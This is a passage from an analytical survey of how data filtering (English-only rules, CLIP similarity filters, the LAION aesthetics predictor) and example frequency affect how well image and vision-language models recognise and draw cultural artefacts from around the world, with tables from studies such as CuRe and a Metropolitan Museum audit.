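The English-only models did best on ImageNet and COCO, the two tests developers report most often, and worst on the four international ones. Landmarks showed the largest difference. An English-only model misidentified the Milad Tower in Tehran as Toronto's CN Tower, and the cathedral of São Paulo as a basilica in Montreal. Global data helped even more with identifying the country where a GeoDE photograph was taken, raising accuracy from 23.2% to 37.1% with 25 examples per country.

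Gains on Dollar Street were largest for poorer homes. The English-only models identified 29.9% of items from the poorest group of households and 62.4% from the richest, a gap of 32.5 points. Translated global data cut the gap to 27.4 points. On MaRVL, the translated data helped with the Indonesian, Turkish and Mandarin concepts but made little difference for Swahili and Tamil. A global dataset still reflects the web, which has far less content in Swahili than in Mandarin.

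*No Filter* mainly tests filtering by language rather than by CLIP score, but it is relevant because CLIP's filter strongly favours English and many developers apply both. Pouget and colleagues also repeated the comparison after removing about 60% of the pairs with a similarity filter trained on global data. The translated global data still did better than the English-only data on Dollar Street and landmarks, though the two were practically equal on GeoDE. This shows that a similarity filter does not cancel the harm from an English-only rule, but it does not isolate the effect of the similarity filter itself.

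### The CLIP filter at equal size

A later Google study, *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025), isolated the effect of CLIP using three datasets of five billion pairs each. The first was a random sample of pairs with English text, the second contained English pairs that CLIP had selected, and the third contained pairs selected by another filter, which the team had trained on raw web data. The table shows each model's percentage of correct answers after it had processed 30 billion pairs, with the best result in each row in bold.

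| Test | Random English pairs | CLIP filter | Other filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.7 | **76.1** | 73.6 |
| COCO, finding the caption for an image | 63.0 | **66.0** | 63.8 |
| Dollar Street, naming the item | 50.6 | 48.6 | **52.9** |
| Dollar Street, guessing the country | **27.5** | 17.2 | 12.2 |
| Landmarks | **55.8** | 53.6 | 29.8 |

The random and CLIP-filtered sets were the same size and both in English, so the difference between them comes from the filtering. Filtering with CLIP made the model slightly better at ImageNet and much worse at telling countries apart. This is the best evidence that the filter removes culturally valuable material from English data too, although each figure comes from a single model.

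Wang and colleagues write that all the filtered datasets did worse on tests of cultural diversity, but their other filter gave the best results of all at naming household items and very poor results on landmarks. A filter can evidently keep pictures of ordinary stoves from many countries while removing most pictures of temples, so an average over cultural tests can hide large losses of one kind of artefact.

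### Why developers filter, and how they choose

As with text, the main reason to filter is to save computing. In the Google experiment, the CLIP-filtered model's advantage on ImageNet shrank from 3.5 percentage points after one billion pairs to 0.4 after 30 billion, while its disadvantage at guessing the country of Dollar Street photos grew from 4 points to 10. On landmarks, it was ahead until at least 20 billion pairs and behind at 30 billion. Mohri and colleagues found a similar pattern for text. A university team with enough computing for only a short training run may therefore get a better model with the CLIP filter, even for recognising foreign landmarks.

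Which filter looks best also depends on the test. Hong and colleagues note that LAION and DataComp set their thresholds to do well on a particular set of tests, which for DataComp mainly measured object recognition and image retrieval. In the last table, CLIP filtering does best on ImageNet, the other filter does best on Dollar Street items, and using no filter does best on landmarks. Developers most often choose CLIP because nearly everyone reports ImageNet results.

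A multilingual test doesn't necessarily solve this. Crossmodal-3600 has captions in 36 languages for pictures from the regions where people speak them. Pouget and colleagues found that English-only and global models did not perform significantly differently on it when the captions were in English or translated into English. Most of the pictures from non-Western countries seemed to them to be tourists' photographs, and 12 of the 100 from the Arab world showed cars.

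The conflict between the two kinds of test is fairly small. Pouget and colleagues trained one model on an equal mixture of the English and the translated global data. It scored 48.3% on landmarks, most of the way from the English-only result to the global one, and lost only 0.7 points on ImageNet. Training on global data first and finishing with English lost almost nothing on ImageNet, but kept only about a third of the gain on landmarks. A developer can therefore keep most of the performance on both kinds of test, so the argument for using only English data is weak.

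Strict selection doesn't always give the best results on standard tests either. In *FineVision*, Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) had AI models rate the quality of 24 million training samples, mostly questions and answers about images. The models they trained performed best overall on a broad range of samples rather than a set filtered aggressively by these ratings.

### A hundred billion pairs

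Another approach is to collect so many pairs that even rare things appear often enough for a model to learn them. Wang and colleagues gathered 100 billion pairs from the web, removed only harmful images and personal information, and drew random subsets of one billion and ten billion. A dish that appears in 50 of the 100 billion pairs would appear in about five of the ten billion, and would have about a 39% chance of appearing in the set of one billion.

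Each model processed 100 billion pairs in total, so models with smaller datasets went through the same pairs 10 or 100 times. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the largest model.

| Test | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 74.4 | 75.1 |
| Dollar Street, guessing the country | 35.4 | 40.9 | 46.3 |
| Dollar Street, naming the item | 50.0 | 51.4 | 52.7 |
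| Landmarks | 52.0 | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Finding the Telugu caption for an image | 3.6 | 26.9 | 34.7 |

The team reports that the last tenfold increase brought a statistically significant gain on cultural tests and none on Western ones. Most of that gain was in guessing which country a photograph came from. The gain in naming household items and landmarks was a little over one point, not much more than on ImageNet, and a medium-sized model got slightly worse at naming household items. The gap between the richest and poorest homes on Dollar Street narrowed only from 33.0 to 32.1 points.

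Increasing the dataset from ten to 100 billion pairs also did not help the languages with the smallest shares of the data. Results for Telugu, at 0.036% of the pages, improved a great deal. Māori, at 0.001%, would still have about a million pairs in the full dataset, but the largest model found the right Māori caption only about 1% of the time at either size. Few organisations could repeat the experiment, and Google has not released the data.

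### Balancing languages and concepts

A remedy that needs fewer resources is to change how often each pair appears in training. Wang and colleagues raised seven less common languages, including Māori, Swahili and Telugu, to 1% of the training data each. With the full dataset, a medium-sized model found the right Swahili caption 34.2% of the time, up from 20.5%, while the average for more common languages barely fell. Results on the cultural tests improved slightly overall, but the model got no better at naming Dollar Street items, perhaps because repeating the Swahili pairs adds no new photographs of Swahili-speaking homes.

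*Meta CLIP 2*, by Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) at Meta, balances concepts within each language, and does so without using CLIP as a filter. The method starts from a list of concepts for each language, which the team compiled from Wikipedia and WordNet, a dictionary-like database. Software looks for these concepts in the captions and counts the matches. If n captions match a concept and the limit for that language is t, it keeps each of them with a probability of

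min(1, t / n)

If the limit is 20,000 captions per concept, a concept with five million matches, such as "food", keeps 0.4% of them, while one with 50 matches keeps them all. A caption that matches several concepts can be kept for any of them, so "adalu, a Nigerian food" would stay because "adalu" is rare. Each language needs its own limit, because one that suited English would be too high to reduce even the most common concepts in a language with few captions.

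This reverses the effect in the adalu example, because a rare name makes a pair more likely to be kept. It also weakens the usual argument for English-only data, because the worldwide version did slightly better on ImageNet than the English-only version when the model was large enough and had more training pairs. Smaller models still lost some accuracy.

The weak point of *Meta CLIP 2* is its list of concepts, because the method drops any caption that matches none of them. Whether it can keep a photograph captioned only "adalu" depends on whether the word appears in the Wikipedia text that the team used. If too few people have written about the dish, the method could reject the caption, which CLIP's filter would also reject because its model had never learned the word.

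## The LAION aesthetics predictor and museum art

Even if a photograph of adalu passes the CLIP filter, a developer may discard it for not looking good enough. People expect image generators to produce attractive pictures, so developers often score training images for beauty and drop those with low scores. One widely used scoring model is the LAION aesthetics predictor, which LAION's founder, Schuhmann, announced in *LAION-Aesthetics* (2022).

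### How an image gets its score

The predictor estimates how people would answer the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" CLIP first turns the image into a vector x. The predictor then calculates

score = w · x + b

Here w is a list of weights and b is a constant, both learned from images that people had rated. The score doesn't depend on the caption, so the unfamiliar word "adalu" cannot lower it, although a dim kitchen in the photo might. The weights are also the same for every kind of image. If the raters liked bright skies in photographs, a bright sky will also raise the score of a painting, while an image of a carved stool with no sky will not get that increase.

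Schuhmann scored the 2.37 billion LAION images with English captions and published subsets with different minimum scores.

| Minimum score | Images | Share of the images scored |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% |

Raising the minimum from 4.5 to 6.5 therefore leaves about one image in 1,900.

Developers have good reason to use such scores, because much of what a crawler collects is clutter. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) filtered 39 million LAION images by aesthetic score and found that drab images full of text scored low, while paintings and professional-looking photographs scored high.

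### The people who rated the images

The predictor learned from three sets of ratings. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) used public records to trace where each set came from, a method they call trace ethnography. They read blog posts, code and dataset documentation, and found an unlisted YouTube video by Schuhmann through an old message on LAION's chat server.

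| Set | Images | Average ratings per image | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA, photographs from a competition website | 255,530 | 210 | Users of dpchallenge.com, 2002–2012 |
| SAC, AI-generated images | 146,372 | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos, images of logos | 26,730 | 1.5 | 18 AI enthusiasts |

About 300 people rated 40% of the training images. For the AI-generated images, the 50 most active volunteers supplied 87% of the ratings. The documentation for the AI-generated set warns that most of the volunteers probably lived in the United States and Europe, and that their preferences are not universal.

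The photography website was in English. Buschek and Thorp, in *Models All The Way Down*, looked up its 50 most active reviewers and found that 95% of the 41 who gave a location were in the United States, Canada or Europe. They did this about a decade after the ratings in AVA were made, and the most active reviewers may not be typical, but the site probably had few users in Africa or South America.

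Users of the site were also answering a different question from Schuhmann's. They judged how good a photograph was for the theme of a competition, such as skyscapes. Photographs on themes like fear tended to get lower scores. The predictor learned from each photograph's average score, which hides disagreement. A picture that half the voters give 9 and half give 1 averages 5, the same as one that everybody finds ordinary. AVA's creators had found that the most divisive photographs were often unconventional.

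Schuhmann tried more complex models, some of which predicted the ratings slightly better, but he chose the simple one because he preferred how it ranked LAION's images. Other people supplied the ratings, so Taylor and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the predictor was designed to one man's taste.

Other people might have rated the images similarly, even though the raters were a narrow group. Offerman (2023), in *Aesthetics in Visual Training Datasets*, found that where people came from made no difference to how much they liked pictures of buildings. The predictor's scores partly matched their ratings, with the largest gaps at the extremes. But the samples were small, and tastes in buildings may vary less than tastes in masks or textiles.

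*Representing Beauty* (2025) argues more broadly against a purely Western explanation. It finds that different AI models represent images more similarly when the images are aesthetically pleasing, and that this holds even for a version of CLIP trained almost entirely on Chinese data. This is evidence about how models encode pictures, but it doesn't show that people in China would rate those pictures highly.

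### Which image generators used it

The clearest case is Stable Diffusion, whose first version was trained on the subset with scores of at least 5, according to Schuhmann. *LAION-5B* (2022) reports that the project also used LAION's general English collection, so the model was probably trained on many images that the predictor would reject. For version 2, Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* says that the company trained the model from scratch on LAION images that scored at least 4.5, so lower-scoring images had no part in its training.

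Buschek and Thorp say that Midjourney, a commercial image generator, used the subset of images that scored at least 5 to refine its model, but they cite no statement from the company.

Later use is harder to trace because developers disclose less. The model card for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, from 2024, mentions only synthetic data and "filtered publicly available data", as Taylor and colleagues point out. *HiDream-I1* (2025) describes using a LAION aesthetic model but does not give the threshold. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), from the same company, also describes an aesthetic filter without giving the threshold. *BlendFusion* (2026), a method for making synthetic training images, includes the LAION predictor as an optional filter.

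Other developers have replaced the LAION predictor. *WeLM-Image* (2026) trained its own scorer on judgements of which of two images looks better. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) used a general-purpose vision-language model to rate the images, then kept the top 70% by beauty among those that had passed earlier checks. This cut is much looser than any in the table above. Nobody has tested whether these newer scorers share the LAION predictor's preferences.

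Researchers also use the predictor to judge generated images. A generator that produces images in a style the predictor scores poorly will be rated lower, whatever it was trained on.

### Scores for the Metropolitan Museum

To find out which images the predictor scores highly, Taylor and colleagues ran it on 249,351 public-domain images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. They focused on a threshold of 6.5, which researchers often use to identify high-quality images, but only 177 images reached it. The table uses a threshold of 6 instead and shows nine of the museum's 19 departments and collections.

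| Department | Images | Median score | Scored 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 (21%) |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 (8%) |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 (4%) |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 474 (4%) |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 5.06 | 435 (0.7%) |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 (0.1%) |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 (0.03%) |
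| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 (0.02%) |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor rates Western art above art from the rest of the world. Their most striking evidence is that nothing in the museum department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania received a high score. They acknowledge that this department is a leftover of the colonial category of "primitive art". It groups Benin bronzes with Peruvian textiles, so its results cannot show how either scored on its own.

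### Culture or medium

European sculpture and decorative arts did almost as badly. They make up 15% of the museum images but only 0.4% of those that scored 6 or more. If the 6,191 images from Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania had reached 6 at the same rate as European sculpture, about two would have done so, and there would still have been a 14% chance that none did. The two departments' median scores are almost equal. Greek and Roman art has the lowest median, although it is central to the Western canon.

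The predictor evidently gives higher scores to flat pictures than to photographs of objects. Of the 177 images that scored 6.5 or higher, 72 were oil paintings, 60 were Japanese woodblock prints, 26 were watercolours and 15 were photographs. The rest were two drawings, a tempera painting and a piece of stained glass.

The predictor also rates some kinds of flat pictures higher than others. Taylor and colleagues scored 81,444 images from WikiArt, an online art encyclopedia. These are mostly by Western artists of the 19th and 20th centuries, so differences in their scores reflect style and subject more than culture. Landscapes, cityscapes and portraits made up 39% of the images but 73% of those that scored at least 6.5. Of the 384 pictures by Édouard Cortès and Antoine Blanchard, who painted Paris streets, 376 reached 6.5, compared with one of Picasso's 762 and none of Dalí's 479. None of the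 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6, the same result as for the African, ancient American and Oceanian works.

Medium and realism therefore explain much of the gap between departments. Testing whether culture also matters would require comparing works in the same medium, photographed in the same way, such as wooden figures from West Africa and from medieval Germany. Average scores would be more useful than counts of works scoring above 6, since hardly any sculpture scores that high. The paper makes no such comparison. It lists the media of the 177 top images, but not how many works in each medium came from each culture or how they scored.

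A rough comparison in the published figures favours a non-Western tradition. Sixty Japanese woodblock prints scored at least 6.5, compared with 13 of the 60,889 images in the Drawings and Prints department. Taylor and colleagues attribute the high Japanese scores to the West's long and often racist fascination with Asian art. That fascination may have shaped the raters' taste, but this explanation is hard to test because Western attitudes could account for either high or low scores. A simpler explanation is that many of these prints are colourful landscapes. Hokusai and Hiroshige, both known for landscapes, made 55 of the 177 top images.

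*Disentangling Algorithmic Bias from Archival Artifacts* (Singh, Bhatia and Joshi, 2026) shows how an audit can account for medium. The study used CLIP to score 743 works from the same museum for qualities such as being a masterpiece, and found no significant difference between male and female artists after controlling for medium, century and image shape. This result cannot settle the question about culture, because the study used a different scorer and almost none of the artists came from outside Europe and the United States.

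A low score can keep an artefact out of a dataset whatever the reason for the score. If a people's finest art is carving or weaving, a filter that scores paintings higher will remove more of it than of Dutch art, even if it scores Dutch and Yoruba carvings alike. The remedy does depend on the reason. Adding Nigerian raters might correct a bias against Nigerian styles, but a bias toward flat pictures would need separate thresholds for objects and paintings.

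### Scored images and removed images

Scoring museum images tests the predictor but does not show how many artworks an aesthetics filter removed. The filter can remove a museum photograph only if the photograph was on a page that Common Crawl saved, had an English caption and passed LAION's CLIP filter. The same object may also appear in a visitor's snapshot, which could get a different score.

The effect on Stable Diffusion also depends on lower thresholds than those in the audit. At least half of the images from Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania would pass version 2's minimum of 4.5, since their median score is 4.71, but at least half of the Greek and Roman images would fail. With a minimum of 5, at least half the images from either department would fail, while most European paintings would pass. The complete exclusion at a minimum of 6 matters mainly for the small, high-scoring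 subsets researchers use to refine models.

Taylor and colleagues also studied actual filtering by comparing captions in the 6.5 subset with those in the 4.5 subset. Captions that mention women were more likely than average to reach the higher subset, and those that mention men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely. Captions with words for Muslims or Jews did worse than those with words for Hindus, Buddhists or Christians. Captions with words for African and Asian people did better than those with words for European people, which does not fit a simple preference for the West, although captions seldom mention that somebody is white. The comparison did not measure how filtering affected artefacts, and it left out the roughly 1.2 billion images that scored below 4.5.

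LAION published the web address of each image, so a direct count should be possible. Researchers could find the images from museum websites and compare each department's share before and after each threshold.

### Inclusion and plural measures

Taylor and colleagues advise against building a fairer predictor that admits more kinds of art, partly because being included can itself do harm. The predictor tends to score images of women highly, and women are also the main targets of apps that generate fake nude images. The 6.5 subset draws heavily on sites where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work, such as DeviantArt and 500px, so their pictures may be helping to train the systems that are taking their jobs. The audit does not show that the predictor caused either harm, but it gives a reason to ask people before collecting more of their images.

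They also object that no single number can represent beauty for everyone. They propose descriptive measures instead. Developers would state how photorealistic an image is, or which visual tradition it belongs to, without treating either as a sign of quality. AVA's creators had already done something similar by sorting photographs into 14 styles, such as motion blur and long exposure. Taylor and colleagues mention Hunyuan-DiT, an image generator that Tencent designed to handle Chinese visual elements, as an example of stating which visual culture a model is meant for.

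With descriptive labels, a developer would still have to choose how many carvings a dataset should contain, and could choose badly, but other people could see the choice and object to it. Taylor and colleagues doubt that companies will want this, because a company that admits its model suits some traditions better than others can no longer advertise it as the best overall.

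## CuRe: how often an artefact appears and how well image models draw it

Filters reduce the number of pages and photographs that show an artefact such as adalu. The harm to a model depends on how its performance changes with the number of examples. Researchers first measured this relationship for trivia and common objects, and *CuRe*, a 2025 test of image generators, then measured it for cultural artefacts.

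### Trivia questions and document counts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, asked language models trivia questions and counted the training documents relevant to each question. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The counts are rough, since in a sample of these documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question.

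BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. If n is the number of documents, a line through those two points is

accuracy (%) = 15 + 10 · log₁₀(n)

Each tenfold increase in documents therefore adds ten percentage points to accuracy. Suppose 50 documents are relevant to a question about adalu and 50,000 to one about pizza. The expected accuracy would be 32% for adalu and 62% for pizza. A filter that keeps a tenth of the documents would lower both by ten points. Restoring the lost accuracy would take only 45 documents for adalu, compared with 45,000 for pizza.

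The line also implies that uneven filtering can do less harm than retention rates suggest. If a filter keeps 15% of one group's documents and 30% of everyone else's, the group loses only about three points more. But this holds only while some documents survive. The formula is undefined at zero documents, and Kandpal and colleagues left out questions for which they found none.

People who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that rare facts aren't inherently harder. The team also tested for a causal effect by deleting from C4 all the documents relevant to a sample of questions and training a new model on the rest. The new model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It did about as badly as before on questions that had few, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about the rarest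 facts.

*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* suggests a reason for the pattern. Each time a model trains on a fact, it becomes slightly more likely to produce that fact, but later training on other text partly undoes the gain. A fact that seldom appears loses most of its gain before it appears again.

### Concepts in images and captions

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) found the same relationship in image models. They took 4,029 concepts from existing tests and counted the training pairs in which each concept appeared in both the caption and the image. Across 34 models, each further gain of the same size in performance required multiplying the number of examples again.

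The relationship persisted after researchers removed the 50 million training pairs most similar to the test images. It also appeared in models trained on a dataset of artificial images and captions with a different mix of concepts. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) later found larger errors for rarer concepts in four image generators.

The evidence is stronger for recognising objects than for drawing them. The main results for image generators use an automatic score for beauty, which doesn't measure whether a dish has the right ingredients. Udandarao and colleagues report similar trends for human ratings and for scores of how well an image matches its prompt. They also averaged the results over many concepts with similar counts, so a single concept can be far from the average trend.

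### What CuRe measures

*CuRe* gives each of its 300 Wikimedia artefacts a name, a type and a country. The artefacts come from 64 countries, and their 32 types, such as dumplings, hats and bridges, fall within the six groups.

The researchers gave image generators prompts with more or less detail. Banku, a dish from Ghana, shows how much this can matter.

| Prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| "An image of banku" | A bank |
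| "An image of banku, from Ghana" | A man |
| "An image of banku, a type of dumpling from Ghana" | A generic dumpling |

If a generator draws a dish properly only after the prompt explains what it is, it has probably not learned the name. One of the study's scores measures this by comparing images with the generator's own pictures of the type, in this case dumplings:

score = 0.5 + (similarity with name and type) − (similarity with name only)

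When the prompt gave only the name, images of pierogi had a similarity of 0.83 to the generator's images of dumplings, and images of banku had 0.49. If adding "a type of dumpling" raised these to 0.85 and 0.80, pierogi would score 0.52 and banku 0.81. Banku's higher score would indicate that the generator relied more on the explanation to draw it.

This method needs no real photographs, but it cannot distinguish the correct dish from a generic one. Banku is a ball of cooked maize and cassava dough, so an image can look more like other dumplings without looking more like banku. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored well for its image of tallarín saltado, a Peruvian noodle dish, but people from Peru gave the image the lowest possible rating, and one said that the noodles looked like worms.

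### Checking the scores against people

The researchers hired three people from each artefact's country to rate, from 1 to 5, images of it generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1 [dev]. Raters compared each image with real photographs and judged how likely it was to show the named artefact and how likely the item was to be found in their country.

CuRe compares scores with people's ratings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the artefacts in the same order, −1 if the order is reversed and 0 if there is no relationship. For the two newer generators, the correlation between the score above and people's ratings of similarity was between −0.30 and −0.38. It should be negative, because a high score means that the name alone was not enough. Comparing images directly with real photographs matched the ratings somewhat better, with correlations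 of 0.39 to 0.46. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the score above was almost unrelated to the ratings.

*CuRe* therefore provides a useful hint when no photographs are available, but the ratings are much better evidence about any particular artefact. They still need careful interpretation. Two raters saw a Norwegian landscape presented as an image of a *Hardangerbunad*, a traditional costume. Both noticed that it contained no costume, but one gave it 5 for how likely it was to be found in Norway and the other gave it 1. The question of whether an image shows the named artefact is less ambiguous, so the comparisons below use it where possible.

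### Counts in LAION

The team then searched for each artefact's name in the captions of the LAION data used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5. The match counts had a long tail in all six groups, and many artworks and buildings had very few matches. The table shows how closely the counts correlated with people's ratings of whether an image showed the named artefact.

| Group | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | FLUX.1 [dev] |
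|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Celebrations | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Fashion | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| People | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Architecture | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Art | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

CuRe describes the correlations for the first four groups as large, which is fair for food but overstated for the people group. Each group has only 50 artefacts, so a correlation below about 0.28 could easily be due to chance. Only food and celebrations are above that for all three generators.

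CuRe attributes the weak results for art and architecture to the many very small counts. This makes sense, because if most paintings have only a handful of matches, ranking them by count is nearly arbitrary. The type of object may matter too. Cooks make a dish in many ways, so images of it can differ and still be correct, whereas a palace has one correct appearance. A generator could learn the general style of Iranian palaces from thousands of photographs and still fail to draw the Golestan Palace.

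Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX, have not published the training data for the two newer generators. LAION counts still predicted these generators' ratings in some groups, so the team expects their training data to have a similar long tail. Another possible explanation is that famous dishes, which tend to appear more often on the web, are also easier to draw, perhaps because they have distinctive shapes. To separate the effect of frequency from that of ease of drawing, researchers would have to train two image generators, one with the photographs of a dish and one without, as Kandpal and colleagues did with documents.

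How often an artefact appears also doesn't depend simply on whether it comes from a rich or a poor country. Raters scored how closely generated images resembled the named artefact, and North American artefacts averaged 2.97. European artefacts averaged 2.26, almost the same as African (2.27) and Asian (2.25) ones. The European artefacts include obscure monuments as well as famous foods, and the team did not match artefacts from different continents for fame, so these averages don't show how well a generator draws each continent's culture as a whole.

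### What a name count misses

A search for one spelling of a name misses the others, which is a particular problem for names that people write in several ways in the Roman alphabet. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) used Roman spellings of Tamil and Malayalam names because image generators barely support the original scripts. When the researchers asked Stable Diffusion 3 for a "Chundan Vallam", a racing boat from Kerala, it produced images of homes, people and food. English speakers often call it a snake boat, so LAION could contain many photographs of the boat under that name. A search for the Malayalam name would miss them, and the prompt would not make use of them either.

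Because performance follows the logarithm of the count, a small undercount has little effect on the analysis. Missing half of an artefact's photographs would lower the base-10 logarithm by only 0.3. But if the count misses 99% of them because they are labelled with a different name, the logarithm falls by 2, enough to make a common artefact look rare.

A caption can also name something that the image does not show. Udandarao and colleagues found that the caption and image had no concept in common in 5% to 36% of pairs, depending on the dataset. LAION-400M had the lowest rate, presumably because its builders had used CLIP to remove mismatched pairs. The *CuRe* counts are based on captions alone, so they include any mismatched pairs that remain.

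Some names have more than one meaning. "Damper" is an Australian bread but also a device that reduces vibration, so counting the word would greatly overstate the number of pictures of the bread. CuRe discarded such names. This makes its counts more accurate, but probably also removes some of the artefacts that image generators draw worst. A few problems remained. For *pabellón criollo*, a Venezuelan dish, a generator drew a pavilion, which is what *pabellón* normally means.

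CuRe's largest gap in coverage is among the rarest artefacts. CuRe excluded a country from a category if Wikimedia had fewer than four matching images. Its correlations therefore cover only artefacts that are already documented, and cannot show what happens when the count is zero.

### Tests of newer generators

General image quality has improved much faster than cultural accuracy in tests that measure both. Ratings on a public leaderboard suggest that ordinary users would prefer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, from 2024, to version 1.5, from 2022, in 93% of direct comparisons. But the *CuRe* raters gave the newer model only 2.53 out of 5 for how closely its images resembled the named artefact, compared with 2.18 for the older model.

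*Exposing Blindspots* (2025) tested five open models, including Qwen-Image and HiDream-I1, with prompts about six countries. When a prompt named no country, the images most resembled those for the United States. In a second experiment, the researchers told models to edit an image five times to represent a particular country. A standard automatic score for matching the prompt stayed level or rose slightly, but ratings by people from those countries fell sharply.

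The best models of 2026 are considerably stronger. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), experts gave OpenAI's GPT Image 2 an average of 9.10 out of 10, compared with 5.25 for GPT Image 1 and 2.70 for the original Qwen-Image. That benchmark tests general ability, but the improvement extends to at least some cultural artefacts. *WeGenBench* (2026) found that leading models accurately drew the structure of samurai armour in the style of a Japanese woodblock print, while some weaker ones relied on Western stereotypes. However, samurai armour is famous, so this result is little evidence that the models can draw banku.

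*ToolArtist* (2026) reports less favourable results on a broader test, with 732 prompts covering 244 countries and regions. An automated judge checks each image for expected details such as local clothing, buildings and tools. Two of Google's image models, Nano Banana and Nano Banana Pro, scored about 30 and 29, presumably out of 100. On WISE, another test of world knowledge, they scored 0.89 and 0.87 out of 1. The two tests are scored differently, and an image can lose points on the first for omitting a detail even if it shows nothing wrong. Still, the low scores suggest that even strong generators leave out much local detail.

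None of these newer tests compares results with the number of training examples. They show that the best generators have improved, but not whether the gap between common and rare artefacts has narrowed.

They also focus on what an artefact looks like. *Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models Have a Lot to Learn* (Yadav, Tilton and colleagues, 2025) reviews 35 papers on images and culture and argues that tests of models that interpret images too often stop at naming objects. It gives the example of a dataset that includes a question about the name of a Philippine rice cake but none about who makes the cake or whether it has religious meaning.

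### Larger models and better use of rare examples

Larger models seem better at recognising rare things. Udandarao and colleagues tested 40 versions of CLIP on 290 of the rarest concepts they found, such as eggnog and the tropical kingbird. Accuracy was up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet, but among the larger models, each point gained on ImageNet came with a gain of about 1.6 points on the rare concepts.

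Kandpal and colleagues were much less optimistic about increasing model size alone. They estimated that a language model would need between a quadrillion and a quintillion parameters (the paper gives both figures), thousands to millions of times as many as BLOOM, to do well on questions that few training documents cover. The estimate is a poor forecast for current models because it extends the trend for one family of 2022 models far beyond the data and assumes that nothing else about training improves. Badhe and colleagues nevertheless conclude in their 2026 survey that failures on rare and cultural knowledge have persisted as average performance has risen.

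Developers can also change which examples a model learns from. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports that web data makes a model use much of its capacity on repetitive pictures, such as generic portraits, so its developers rebalanced their data to cover more concepts instead of only adding more pairs. *LACON* (2026) describes a model trained on unfiltered images with labels for their quality. In the examples shown, it drew rare concepts better than a comparison model. Its developers attribute this to filters discarding relevant images. The approach is promising for cultural artefacts because a model can learn what adalu contains from a poor photograph, while the quality label lets users ask for a sharper picture. However, chosen examples are weak evidence of how often the approach works.

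Synthetic images are another option. *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) trained small add-ons to a model on limited samples of rare styles and compositions, used them to generate more images, and mixed a small proportion into the main training data. It reports better results on rare categories but gives no separate result for cultural artefacts.

This kind of fine-tuning could make a few good photographs of adalu more useful, because the dish would appear more often in the training data, but it would not add information that the photographs lacked. If all of them showed adalu from one restaurant, a thousand synthetic copies would make that restaurant's version look like the only one. People who know the dish would also need to check the copies, since errors from the add-on would otherwise enter the training data.

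### Looking up an artefact

A model may not need to remember an artefact if it can look it up. Kandpal and colleagues tested this by giving language models the Wikipedia passage that contained each answer. Accuracy rose greatly, especially for rare facts. Finding passages with ordinary keyword search also helped for both rare and common facts, although the search was somewhat less likely to find the right passage for a rare fact.

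However, every question in this experiment had an answer in Wikipedia. Many cultural artefacts have no such page. If p is the chance of finding a good page, g is the accuracy with that page and m is the accuracy from memory, the overall accuracy is

p·g + (1 − p)·m

The table uses invented values for p and sets g at 90%. It takes m from the line for BLOOM, with 50,000 documents for pizza and five for each rare dish.

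| Dish | Chance of finding a good page | Accuracy from memory | Accuracy with look-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 95% | 62% | 89% |
| Rare dish with a good page | 80% | 22% | 76% |
| Rare dish with almost no record | 10% | 22% | 29% |

Retrieval narrows the gap between pizza and the well-documented rare dish from 40 points to 13, but widens the gap between pizza and the undocumented dish to 60. It therefore helps most with well-documented artefacts that appear too rarely for a model to memorise.

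The formula is also optimistic because it assumes a bad page does no harm. A model that searched *WorldCuisines* for a Nigerian pottage could find the photograph of potato pottage with truffle and copy it. A search tool would probably also have missed the Cameroonian dishes that a World Wide Dishes contributor could not find online.

Image generators need a description or photograph precise enough to draw from. Developers sometimes have a language model expand a short prompt, but this helps only if the added text is specific. In the study of Indian artefacts, the expanded prompt for a mridangam would have suited almost any drum. It began by calling the mridangam "a traditional percussion instrument" and then described the decorated cloth beneath it. DALL-E 3 also failed to draw a jebena, an Ethiopian coffee pot, even when the *CuRe* prompt named the country.

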